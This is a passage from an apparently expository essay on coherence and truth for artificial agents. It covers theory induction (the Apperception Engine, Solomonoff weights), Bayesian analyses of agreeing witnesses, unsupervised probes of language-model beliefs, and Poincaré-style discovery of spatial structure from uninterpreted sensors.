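| Nothing | 97.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Conceptual unity | 5.3 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Spatial unity | 95.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Preference for low cost | 96.7 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
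| Requirement to explain the readings | 5.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The paper's introduction mentions tests of all four unity conditions, but the reported experiments cover only two. Removing conceptual unity was disastrous because no two facts are incompatible without constraints. New facts therefore never replace old ones, and a cell that has once been on stays on forever. This shows that a theory needs some concepts that exclude each other, but not that a more tightly unified theory is more likely to be true.

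Spatial unity made very little difference. Without it, the engine solved four fewer of the 256 automata and one fewer letter sequence. Its results on the music tasks could not change, because the experimenters had supplied the order of the notes, which already connected all the sensors. Evans and colleagues say they included the condition in deference to Kant, and they accept that some domains may not need it.

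The tests were also very different from a robot's situation in a corridor. Every reading arrived as a symbol, so some other process had already converted the raw input. Evans and colleagues mention a later version in which a small neural network does this conversion, and the solver finds the network's settings together with the rules. The sequences were short, with averages between 28 and 266 bits, and the rules were deterministic. The experimenters supplied a series of templates for each domain, as well as the order of the alphabet. The engine also could not take actions to test its theory.

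### Learning laws by acting

In *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models Through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that learns a theory while it acts. The agent has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without walking into lava. Before each step, it predicts what will change. If something else changes, it builds rules that would have predicted that change, and if a predicted change doesn't happen, it deletes the rules responsible.

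The agent builds a rule by filling in a template such as "P holds between X and Y if Q holds between X and some Z, and R holds between Z and Y". When none of its concepts fits, it invents one and defines it with another rule. One invented concept meant roughly "moving", and the agent used it in one rule about changing position and another about dying.

By step 23 the theory had settled at 43 rules, 28 of which defined invented concepts. The agent reached the goal on its second attempt, whereas PPO, a standard learning method for neural networks, first succeeded on its 129th. The theory also worked on a larger grid without further learning.

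The game is deterministic, however, and the agent sees all of it. The researchers also chose the templates and the basic concepts, so every concept the agent invents combines things it could already describe. The agent tests a rule only when it happens to use it. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues suggest that a future version could test a rule by deliberately creating the situation it describes.

Chance events are harder to explain, since one surprising outcome no longer refutes a law. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) studied them in *One Life to Learn*, using a version of the survival game Crafter. Their system, OneLife, plays a single game without any goal or reward, and a language model chooses its actions. For each change in the record, a language model then writes a small program that could explain it. Such a program might give the probabilities of a zombie's next moves. OneLife weights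 the programs by how well they predict the record, and the weights of those that predict poorly fall towards zero.

Khan and colleagues tested whether OneLife could identify the real next state among 7 to 11 candidates, the rest of which broke the game's rules. It ranked the real state first 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent for an earlier way of weighting the programs and 8.5 percent for a random model. It did better than the earlier method in 16 of 23 scenarios. In three planning tests, it correctly predicted which of two plans would work better.

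The earlier method again shows that a model can have low error without predicting well what happens next. On average, its predicted states needed about 11 corrections to match the real ones, compared with about 122 for the random model, but it was hardly better than the random model at picking out the real state. Most of a game's state stays the same from one step to the next, so a model can get most of it right without predicting what changes.

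OneLife received a complete description of each state, which already included words such as "zombie" and "health", so it had to find the laws but not the objects. The Apperception Engine is older and works on much smaller problems, but unlike both of these systems, it can posit things that its input leaves out.

### Many theories for one stream

An agent that is free to posit unseen things can explain the same readings in many ways. Evans and colleagues give two more theories of the two sensors, and both have all four kinds of unity:

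- Hidden states: there is no third cell. Each sensor passes through three internal states in turn, and is on in two of them and off in the other. The two sensors start in different states. This theory costs 16.
- Moving sensors: there are three fixed cells, two black and one white. The sensors move from cell to cell, and a sensor is on whenever it is in a black cell. This theory costs 17.

These theories and the ring theory imply the same readings at every step, but they differ on whether there is a third cell and whether anything moves. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data. If the agent can only watch, no future reading will help it choose among them.

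Acting might help the agent choose between these theories. Suppose it could switch cell b off at step 1. On the ring theory, c would then be off at step 2, and a would be off at step 3, when it would otherwise have been on. If each sensor instead runs through its own hidden states, switching b off would have no effect on a. The experiment could therefore rule out one of these theories, but not every rival, because someone could always propose a more complicated theory that fits the result.

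Other theories fit the same past readings but predict different future ones. Suppose a lamp has gone on, off, on, off, on, off, on. A theory with two rules, "on leads to off" and "off leads to on", predicts that the lamp will be off next. Another theory gives the lamp seven hidden states, one for each step, with a rule for what the lamp does in each. It fits all seven readings and has all four kinds of unity, but it predicts that the lamp will stay on, because it has no rule for leaving the seventh state. The next reading will refute one of the two theories. But if the lamp goes off, a theory with eight hidden states will fit all eight readings equally well.

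### Weighting theories by length

The engine prefers the cheaper theory. In the lamp example, the theory with two rules costs 5 (one initial fact and two rules of two statements each), and the list of seven states costs 28. In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of induction, turned this kind of preference into a rule for assigning probabilities. Consider every computer program that would output the data so far, and give each one the weight

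2^(−length of the program in bits).

Each additional bit halves the weight. To predict the next reading, add up the weights of the programs that predict "on" and compare the total with that of the programs that predict "off". Evans and colleagues use the same weights for theories in a version of the engine that tolerates wrong readings. If we treat cost as length in bits, and suppose that the three theories of the two sensors are the only ones, the result is:

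| Theory | Cost | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with an unseen cell | 12 | 1/4,096 | 91% |
| Hidden states | 16 | 1/65,536 | 6% |
| Moving sensors | 17 | 1/131,072 | 3% |

In practice each statement would take several bits to write down. At five bits per statement, the ring theory would be about a million times as probable as the theory with hidden states, instead of 16 times.

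There is a good argument for using such weights to make predictions. Suppose the weights add up to at most 1, which a suitable way of writing programs guarantees, and some program of length L produces the stream.

1. At each step, predict whatever the programs with the larger total weight predict.
2. If the prediction is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong, and they drop out.
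3. After k mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2^(−k).
4. The program that produces the stream never drops out, so the remaining weight is always at least 2^(−L).
5. So k can't be greater than L.

If a 100-bit program produces the stream, the agent will make at most 100 mistakes, however long it lives. No agent can follow this method exactly, because no general procedure can determine whether a program will eventually produce an output or run forever. As a practical substitute, the engine searches through ever larger templates.

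The argument is about predictions, and the three theories of the two sensors always make the same predictions. The agent would make no more mistakes in the future believing in moving sensors than believing in the ring. The 91 percent for the statement "there is a third cell" comes entirely from the weights.

### Whether the simpler theory is more likely to be true

One objection is that a theory's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the engine's designers had included a symbol of length 1 that means "passes through three states in turn". The theory with hidden states could use it in place of three rules with a total length of 6. Its length would fall from 16 to 11, and it would become shorter than the ring theory without any change to the sensors.

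The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem for ordinary words in the 1950s. Call something "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. In English, "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis, but in a language that has "grue" as a basic word and no word for green, "all emeralds are grue" is simpler.

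Defenders of Solomonoff's method can partly answer this by pointing out that any general programming language can run another's programs through a translator, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length to a program. This fixed amount matters less to prediction as the stream gets longer. But a translator can easily be longer than the 300 bits that were too many for any of the engine's sequences. And if two theories agree on every reading, the language still influences the choice between them, even with an endless stream.

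The other objection is that the world may not be simple. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet as a simple explanation for the orbit of Uranus, and another for the orbit of Mercury, but he was right only about Uranus.

The engine's good results are limited evidence on this question, since the experimenters chose worlds with short descriptions. The automata's cells follow rules that fit on one line. Evans and colleagues used a letter sequence only if every theory almost as short as the shortest one gave the same continuation. They left out sequences like a, b, b, c, c, which could continue with another c (one a, two b's, three c's) or with a d (the pairs ab, bc, cd). Even so, for seven of the 256 automata the engine found a theory that fitted all the readings and had all four kinds of unity but made a wrong prediction.

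Some preference for short theories is hard to avoid. There are infinitely many theories, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so beyond some length every theory must have a very low probability. An agent can still prefer a particular thousand-page theory to every one-page theory.

A short theory that fits a long stream is evidence that the stream has a pattern. Suppose that a 40-bit program reproduces a 60-bit stream. There are fewer than 2^41 programs of 40 bits or less, and 2^60 possible streams of 60 bits. If the stream had come from coin tosses, the chance that any of these programs would reproduce it would be less than one in 500,000. The agent can therefore be confident that its stream has a pattern. The fit doesn't establish what produces the pattern, because all three theories of the two sensors fit the same one.

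### How far unity is a test of coherence

Coherence theorists have had trouble saying what a system of beliefs needs besides consistency. The unity conditions give an exact answer that a program can apply. Static unity is a kind of consistency, temporal unity requires general laws, and the other two conditions require connections among objects and among concepts.

But these conditions exclude very little as a test of truth. Evans and colleagues prove that every stream that respects the constraints on its sensors has at least one unified theory, so even a stream of coin tosses would pass. The proof builds a list of hidden states like the one for the lamp, then adds an object called the world and makes everything else a part of it, which is enough for spatial unity. The conditions become useful when the engine also looks for a short theory, because a list of states is long.

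When the engine no longer had to explain the sensory readings, its theories were as unified and simple as before, but their predictions were right between 3 and 5 percent of the time. Evans and colleagues used this result only to check that their scoring worked, but it also quantifies Russell's objection that a coherent story can be false.

The engine must explain its readings and can't adjust them to suit its theory. The original version treats every reading as final, much as Schlick wanted to treat what he saw. This is too strict, because when one reading in twenty was wrong, the engine added three hidden states just to count the steps until the error. The version that tolerates errors can reject a reading, as Neurath would allow, but each rejection counts against the theory. On ten simple sequences, it was still right 88 percent of the time with 30 percent of the readings mislabelled,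 while the original did no better than chance after any error. However, the tolerant version needs more data, about 30 steps for patterns that the original finds in 10.

A theory that explains the sensory stream may still not match whatever produces it. The robot and its twin would construct the same theory, including the same wall, from the same readings. But "there is a third cell" means something different from Ring's predictions about touch. It can't just be a summary of predictions, because the theory with hidden states makes all the same predictions without a third cell. The statement is true if there is a third cell, and the engine's evidence for it is that it belongs to the simplest unified theory that explains the readings.

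Someone who knows what produces the readings can check how reliable this kind of evidence is. In the occlusion tests, the experimenters knew where each object was while it was hidden, and the engine correctly inferred all the hidden positions in 18 of 20 tasks. They had given the engine the list of objects and the layout of the grid, and they had made every object move at a constant speed.

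## When agreement among internal sources is evidence of truth

The original Apperception Engine took its sensor readings at face value. An agent that instead doubts its senses and memories can still check whether they agree. In 1946 C. I. Lewis described rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may do little to confirm the story, but together they can make it very probable, because separate witnesses are unlikely to invent the same falsehood. *The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson, 2005) explains that Lewis also counted the senses and memory as sources of reports. A single memory from the age of five deserves little trust, but it can become highly probable if many others fit with it.

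Suppose one corridor in a hundred ends in a glass wall, which is hard to see. The robot has several sources that might reveal one, such as reflections in the camera image, echoes from a sonar and a stored map. Each source reports a glass wall 60 percent of the time if there is one and 20 percent of the time if there isn't, so a report is three times as likely if the statement "there is a glass wall ahead" is true. The odds that the statement is true start at 1 to 99, and by Bayes' rule each independent report multiplies them by 3.

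| Reports of a glass wall | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 99 | 0.01 |
| Five independent reports | 243 to 99 | 0.71 |
| Ten independent reports | 59,049 to 99 | 0.998 |
| Five copies of one report | 3 to 99 | 0.03 |
| Any number of uninformative reports | 1 to 99 | 0.01 |

Copies of the first report add no evidence, so the odds go up only once. An uninformative report is equally likely with or without a glass wall, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

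Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources could have gone wrong in many different ways. Suppose the robot has two separate records of which of 10,000 squares on its map contains the charging station. Its memory has deteriorated, so each record has only a 10 percent chance of being intact, and a damaged record shows a random square. If the robot reads one record and it shows square 4,217, there is a 10 percent chance that the station is there. If the other record shows the same square, the chance rises to about 99 percent, because two damaged records would almost never match.

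### Independence and copying

These calculations require the sources to be independent in a particular sense. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) defines it. Once the robot knows whether there is a glass wall, one source's report must not make another's any more or less likely. Before the robot knows, independent reports usually do make each other more likely. If the sonar detects glass, the robot should expect the camera to detect it too, because it now has more reason to think the glass is there.

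Even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all the robot's sources are repeating a single report, perhaps because they all draw on the same old map. Five agreeing reports then raise the probability of a glass wall to only 0.06, instead of 0.71, and ten raise it to only 0.03. Ten independent sources that each detect glass 60 percent of the time would all detect it less than 1 percent of the time, whereas copies always agree. Perfect agreement among imperfect sources is therefore mostly evidence of copying. After five agreeing reports, the probability that they are copies is already about 95 percent.

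Within a single agent, one source is often copied from another. If the robot's map shows a glass wall because of last week's camera image, the map and the memory of that image count as one source. Similarly, a belief that the robot inferred from another belief doesn't independently support the original. NARS avoids counting the same evidence twice by pooling only evidence that doesn't overlap.

The twin's camera image and bump signal also agree because they share a source, but that source is the simulator rather than a wall.

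### Whether agreement can create credibility

Lewis thought that each report needs at least a little credibility of its own. In 1985, the philosopher Laurence BonJour argued that Lewis's own example showed the opposite. He claimed that enough agreement among independent witnesses leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no witness was credible beforehand.

The answer to BonJour is already in the table of glass-wall reports. If a report is equally likely whether the statement is true or false, it multiplies the odds by 1, and a thousand such reports still leave the odds unchanged. Michael Huemer published an argument like this in 1997, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different things. If one witness says that Robert has a gun and another says that he is a professional criminal, the two claims fit together well. But if each report is worthless on its own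 and the witnesses are independent, the reports don't change the probability that both claims are true.

The proof depends on what "independent" and "worthless" mean. Suppose two warning lamps on the robot each light up half the time, whether or not there is a glass wall. If there is a wall, they always go on and off together. If there isn't, whether one is lit has no bearing on whether the other is. Each lamp alone is worthless, yet seeing both lit doubles the odds of a glass wall. Their agreement is informative only because the link between them depends on the wall, so they are not independent in Olsson's sense.

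Huemer later rejected his own proof and proposed different conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes. Under these, a report has no credibility of its own if it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged when the other witness fails to confirm it. Agreement can still raise the probability. But if it does, the first witness's report must already raise the probability slightly, because the second witness might go on to agree. A report that meets Huemer's condition can therefore still have a little of the credibility that Lewis required.

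Lewis seems to be right about independent sources, but it remains unclear how an agent could know that its memory has any credibility. Lewis argued that anyone who questions the credibility of memory already relies on it, because the idea of an empirical fact would make no sense without some trust in memory. At most, this argument shows that an agent must treat its memory as somewhat credible. The robot's bump switch is in fact credible because of how engineers built it, whether or not the robot can prove this.

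Lewis also thought that the degree of credibility doesn't matter, as long as there is some, but this is true only if the supply of independent reports is unlimited. If each report of a glass wall were 1.1 times as likely when true as when false, instead of 3 times, five reports would raise the probability from 0.01 to only 0.016. The robot would need 58 independent reports to reach 0.71.

### Whether more coherence means more probability

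Agreement on a single statement is the simplest kind of coherence. An agent's beliefs are usually about different things, but they can still support or explain one another to varying degrees. Philosophers have therefore asked whether a more coherent set of beliefs is always more likely to be true as a whole.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that agreement among claims isn't evidence that they are true. Suppose one person says that Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety can't fly. The two claims fit together badly until a third person says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains both. The larger set is more coherent, but it is less likely to be entirely true, because the third claim could be false even if the first two are true.

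This argument leaves out that somebody has reported each claim. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson showed in 2002 that the larger set can be more probable once the reports count as evidence. Suppose Tweety lives in a zoo where 49 percent of the animals are birds that fly, 49 percent are flightless animals other than birds, 1 percent are bats, and 1 percent are flightless birds, half of them penguins. Suppose also that each report is ten times as likely to be made if it is true as if it is false.

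| Claims about Tweety | Probability before any reports | Probability once someone has reported each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, can't fly | 1% | 9% |
| Bird, can't fly, penguin | 0.5% | 33% |

After two reports, the most likely explanation is that one of the two people made a mistake. After three, Tweety can be an ordinary flying bird only if two people made mistakes, which is much less likely.

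The same correction applies to beliefs. What matters to an agent is how probable its beliefs are, given that its senses and memory produced them. Even so, Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no ranking of sets by coherence can always match their probability. They assumed that the sources are independent and equally reliable, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims. For a set of three claims, let a₀ be the prior probability that none of them is false, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. Let x be the chance of a report when its claim is false, divided by the chance when it is true. Once all three reports are in, the probability that every claim is true is

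a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Bovens and Hartmann compared two sets with the same prior probability of being wholly true:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | Result if x = 0.1 | Result if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With good sources (x = 0.1), two mistakes are rare, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false. This is likelier in the first set, so the second set is more probable. With poor sources (x = 0.5), two mistakes are a serious possibility, especially in the second set, so the first set is more probable. Whichever set is ranked as more coherent will therefore be the less probable one at one of these two levels of reliability. The problem doesn't arise for pairs of claims with the same prior probability, at least on the measures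 of coherence that existed at the time.

Olsson proved a separate theorem with just two witnesses who say the same thing. Each witness has some chance of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise the witness guesses, and makes the claim with a chance equal to its prior probability. Compare agreement on a claim whose prior probability is 0.5 with agreement on one whose prior probability is 0.1:

| Chance that a witness is reliable | Probability after both reports, prior 0.5 | Probability after both reports, prior 0.1 |
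|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The order reverses, so a measure that rates one of these agreements as more coherent will sometimes favour the less probable claim. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, for example, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. The first agreement scores 2 and the second scores 10.

Another measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It avoids this result because it gives every perfect agreement a score of 1, but it can score larger groups too low. Two people who both say that a die landed on one score 1. If 99 people say this and one more says that it landed on one or two, the group scores only 0.5, although its reports make it far more probable that the die landed on one.

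Coherentists have several replies. Bovens and Hartmann themselves suggest that some sets can't be ranked by coherence, just as some pairs of paintings can't be ranked by beauty. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that a fair comparison should hold different factors fixed than theirs does, and that some plausible choices avoid their result. But if enough factors are fixed, coherence predicts probability by definition. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, on almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is usually more probable, which makes coherence a useful rule of thumb.

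None of these theorems affects the calculation about the glass wall. Measures of coherence use only the probabilities of the claims, so an agent can't use them to estimate how reliable or how independent its sources are. If it can estimate these another way, it can calculate the probability without a measure of coherence.

### Weighting sources by reliability

A source's track record is one way to estimate its reliability. Schlechta's *A Reliability Theory of Truth* (2018) describes a weather station in Siberia whose operators report the temperature over noisy phone lines. If a trusted thermometer also records the temperature, the listener can later check each report against the record and adjust the reliability assigned to that line. Without the record, the listener can only compare two reports, raising the reliability assigned to both lines if the reports agree and lowering it if they disagree.

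Schlechta (2021), in *Truth and Knowledge*, gives an example of four thermometers in one room. They show 20, 19, 21 and 30 degrees, an average of 22.5. The fourth is far from the average, so Schlechta gives it half the weight of each of the others. If the thermometers show the same values again, the weighted average is about 21.4. Repeating this procedure further reduces the influence of sources that often disagree with the rest.

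This is a sensible way to deal with one bad thermometer among four. But if the three that agree are next to an open window, only the fourth measures the room correctly, and the procedure will gradually remove its influence. A source also gains weight for being close to an average it helped determine. Schlechta proposes attaching a history to each message, so that an agent can recognise its own opinion when it comes back from someone else. This would detect two sources that keep reinforcing each other, but not errors with a shared outside cause, such as the open window.

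Schlechta considers this method a variant of the coherence theory of truth and accepts that nobody can know whether the method moves toward truth or away from it. But Schlechta accepts that the room has a real temperature, so the method, like coherence for Rescher, is only a fallible test of truth.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Under the right conditions, an agent can calculate exactly how accurate its sources are from how often they agree. Suppose three judges each label a long list of statements as true or false. Each judge has a fixed error rate e, which is the same for true and false statements, and their errors are independent. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

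agreement rate = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂.

Let r = 1 − 2e for each judge, so that r is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. The equation then becomes

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = r₁r₂.

Suppose the error rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this sees only the agreement rates:

| Pair | Agreement rate | Product of the r values |
|---|---|---|
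| First and second | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 0.62 | 0.24 |

To find the first judge's error rate, the observer multiplies the two products that involve this judge and divides by the third. This gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is r₁ squared, so r₁ is 0.8 and the error rate is 0.1. The observer can find the other two judges' error rates in the same way, without knowing whether any statement on the list was true.

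However, r₁ could also be −0.8. Three judges with error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would agree just as often, because two judges who are usually wrong also agree with each other. To rule this out, the observer needs to know that at least one judge is better than chance. This is the same small amount of initial credibility that Lewis required.

If the errors aren't independent, the method can reverse the ranking of the judges. Suppose the first two judges copy each other and share an error rate of 0.3, while the third works alone and has an error rate of 0.1. The first two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third 66 percent of the time. From these figures, the method calculates an error rate of 0 for the first two judges and 0.34 for the third.

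With a fourth judge, the observer can detect some copying. If all four judges are independent, the products computed from their agreement rates must satisfy r₁r₂ × r₃r₄ = r₁r₃ × r₂r₄. When the first two judges copy each other, the two sides usually differ.

But no such check can detect a mistake that all the judges make for the same reason. Suppose every judge labels the statements according to what they think most people believe, with a few independent slips. The agreement rates will pass the check, but the error rates that the observer recovers will measure how often each judge departs from popular opinion, which may itself be wrong.

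### What a language model holds true

Large language models are a good test case for these ideas. People want to know which of a model's statements it "holds true", even when nobody can check the answers. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) questions whether a language model holds anything true. It argues that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict the text badly. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give a model's states truth as a goal, and such a model can have beliefs. In practice, though, human raters can reward only what they take to be true.

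In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues used consistency to look for beliefs in language models. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and recorded the model's internal activity for each. Then they trained a simple function of this activity, called a probe, to give each statement a probability of being true. The training used no correct answers. It required only that the two probabilities add up to 1 and that they not both be near one half. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own.

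The requirements don't determine whether a high probability means "true" or "false", for the same reason that three good judges look like three bad ones. More seriously, a probe can be perfectly consistent and confident while ignoring truth. Suppose a probe checks only whether the question contains the word "banana". If it does, the probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0, and otherwise it does the reverse.

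*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves that a probe that tracks any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both requirements. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to a set of film reviews, and the probes often learned to tell the two words apart instead of telling positive reviews from negative ones. In another test, the text mentioned a fictional character's opinion, and probes picked up that opinion.

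*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) uses a much stricter test of consistency. Its algorithm searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It also penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The researchers then trained the model on these labels. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems and on questions about common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. In judging which of two replies was more helpful, it worked better than training on labels from paid human raters.

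The method failed when the researchers tested a concept that didn't stand out in the model. They invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and tried to recover this preference from unlabelled pairs of poems. The resulting labels were no better than guesses. Mutual prediction finds whichever distinction stands out most in the model, so it finds truth only if truth is that distinction. On questions where many people share a misconception, a model could produce consistent labels by repeating what people usually say. This model's good results on such questions suggest that it didn't, but the researchers needed to compare its labels with the correct answers to learn this.

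Some researchers apply coherence to the statements themselves. In a method from the philosopher Paul Thagard, a program records which pairs of statements support each other and which conflict. It then divides the statements into accepted and rejected ones so as to respect as many of these relations as possible. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, propose using language models to identify the relations. In one of their examples, the most coherent divisions all accept that the Dutch parliament is in The Hague, that the prime minister lives there, and that The Hague is the capital. These statements support one another well, but the capital is Amsterdam. Thagard's theory gives some priority to observations, so a program that had read the Dutch constitution could correct the mistake.

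### Coherent explanations and lost contact with the facts

A language model's explanation can also be coherent when the facts don't support it. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) asked a model to improve a computer system in steps, each time describing what it observed, proposing a cause and choosing a change. Chacón Sartori then checked whether the change helped and whether the measurements moved as the explanation implied.

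| Task | Changes that helped | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Making compiled programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Choosing settings for training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one trial of the first task, the model said its changes would help the processor find data in its cache, a small, fast memory, more often. The program became at most about 1 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 percent, so the improvement must have had another cause. In the second task, the model once correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made learning unstable, but its remedy failed, and the network's error on test data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

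Chacón Sartori attributes the difference to how much the model could observe. A processor's counters reveal little about what happens inside it, so the model relied on rules of thumb from its training data. These often work, even when the explanation given for them is wrong. When training a neural network, the model had direct access to the relevant quantities, which helped it diagnose problems but not always fix them.

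Chacón Sartori goes further and argues that greater coherence can go with less contact with reality. The experiments don't establish this, because they never measured coherence. The required format made every explanation orderly, and Chacón Sartori treated coherence as constant. The experiments also used only two tasks, which differed in other ways, such as the number of changes available. But more than half of the explanations in the first task failed, so a well-organised explanation was weak evidence of a correct one in that task.

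The steps of a single explanation are not independent sources of evidence. A model that has assumed a problem with the cache will choose an observation, a cause and a remedy that fit this assumption, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the assumption itself. The model also had access to a separate source, the counter that recorded cache misses. By comparing its prediction with the counter's next reading, the model could have found out from its own data that the explanation was wrong.

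## Discovering the structure of the outside world from inside

The language model could check its explanation against the processor's counter because it knew what the counter measured. An agent newly connected to an unknown body doesn't know what any of its signals mean. One number might come from a camera and another from a thermometer, and a motor command might turn a wheel or close an eyelid. The agent can still work out some facts about its body and the space around it.

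### Sorting unknown sensors

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, tested a learning program on a simulated robot with 29 sensors and two motor signals. Twenty-four sensors formed a ring, and each measured the distance to the nearest object in its direction, except for a broken one that always read 0.2. The other five were a battery gauge and a compass with four outputs. The program received all 29 readings as a plain list of numbers.

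The program sent random motor commands for five minutes and recorded 3,000 sets of sensor readings. It then compared the sensors in pairs. Neighbouring distance sensors usually point at the same wall, so their readings tend to be close at any moment and to have similar distributions over time. The program linked sensors that were alike in both ways, then grouped those connected directly or through other sensors. This put the 23 working distance sensors in one group and left each of the other six sensors on its own.

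Next, the program treated the average difference between two sensors' readings as a distance, and looked for an arrangement of points with those distances. Two dimensions were enough for a good fit, and the 23 points formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor was. The program also tried a range of motor commands, measured how the readings shifted around the ring, and found two basic movements, rotating and advancing. On another simulated robot, which looked down at a picture through a five-by-five grid of light sensors, the program recovered the grid.

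The simulation had no sensor noise, and nothing in the room moved except the robot. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later called this "a very restricted version" of the problem and turned to physical robots.

The method also depends on the wiring. If each input were a different weighted sum of all 29 signals, the inputs would contain the same information, but neighbouring sensors would no longer have similar readings, and the program would not find the ring.

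### Changes that an agent can cancel

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that we learn about space through sensory changes that we can undo by moving, an idea that avoids this problem. He called these changes compensable. Terekhov and O'Regan explain the idea with a red ball in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016). If the ball moves a metre away from you, the image on your retina changes, but you can restore it by walking a metre in the same direction. If the ball turns blue instead, you can't restore the image by moving.

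To use this idea, an agent only has to notice that after some changes it didn't cause, certain commands bring the earlier signals back. It doesn't need to know that it has legs or that it has walked anywhere.

Poincaré inferred that a being that could not move would never acquire the concept of space. *SeeSE3* (2026) tested this on neural networks that receive only images. The networks' internal features did not have the structure of rigid motions, even for small motions, but a small additional network could extract that structure from them, so passive images do contain the information. However, the engineers built the additional network to find a structure they already knew, which Poincaré's motionless being would have no reason to look for.

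### Counting the rigid motions

In *Is there something out there?* (2003), David Philipona, Kevin O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal turned Poincaré's idea into a procedure for finding how many dimensions space has. In a small example, a camera can slide along a rail and adjust its iris, and two lamps can each slide along a parallel rail.

1. While the lamps stay still, the camera can change its signals in two independent ways, by sliding and by adjusting the iris.
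2. While the camera stays still, the lamps can change the signals in two independent ways, because each lamp can slide.
3. If these were all different, there would be four ways in total. But sliding the camera to the left has the same effect as sliding both lamps to the right, so there are only three.
4. The number of changes that either side can produce is therefore 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. This one change is motion along a line.

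The agent can find all three numbers from its signals. It makes many small changes and works out how many numbers it needs to describe the results. Hundreds of signals may change at once, but if every change is a combination of the same three patterns, three numbers are enough to describe it.

Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, applied an improved version to the simulated head of a rat. The head had 80 light-sensitive cells in two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. The simulation mixed these 90 readings at random into 300 sensory channels, and it mixed 300 motor channels into 16 settings of the head. The program had access only to the 600 channels. It found the following numbers:

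| Source of the change in signals | Independent ways | Explanation from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 14 | Six for the position and orientation of the head, and four for each eye |
| Environment | 27 | Nine lamps that can each move in three dimensions |
| Both together | 35 | 27 for the lamps' positions relative to the head, and eight for the eyes |

The body has 14 ways instead of 16 because the pupil and eyelids of an eye both only control how much light enters it. The number of changes that either the body or the environment can produce is

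14 + 27 − 35 = 6.

A rigid object in three-dimensional space has six independent motions, because it can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. In general, a space of n dimensions allows n(n + 1)/2 independent rigid motions, which gives 1 for a line, 3 for a plane and 10 for four-dimensional space. The program also found motor commands that produced the six changes by moving the rat's head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands also moved the eyes and eyelids.

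### Why the wiring makes no difference

If an agent's signals are re-encoded by any rule that keeps different signals different, the agent can still tell apart exactly the same situations as before. Philipona and colleagues consider the set of all joint changes to the motor commands and the environment that leave the signals unchanged. They show that re-encoding never affects this set, and that the set contains everything about the signals that doesn't depend on the encoding.

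They illustrate this with a light sensor and a single lamp. The reading at a given spot depends on how the manufacturer built the sensor, but any such sensor gives equal readings at equal distances from the lamp.

The counting method also requires the re-encoding to be smooth, so that small changes in the signals stay small and independent changes stay independent. The numbers 14, 27, 35 and 6 then stay the same, which is why the program could work with scrambled channels.

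The result depends on several other assumptions:

- The senses are rich enough that, while the body stays still, every change in the environment changes the signals.
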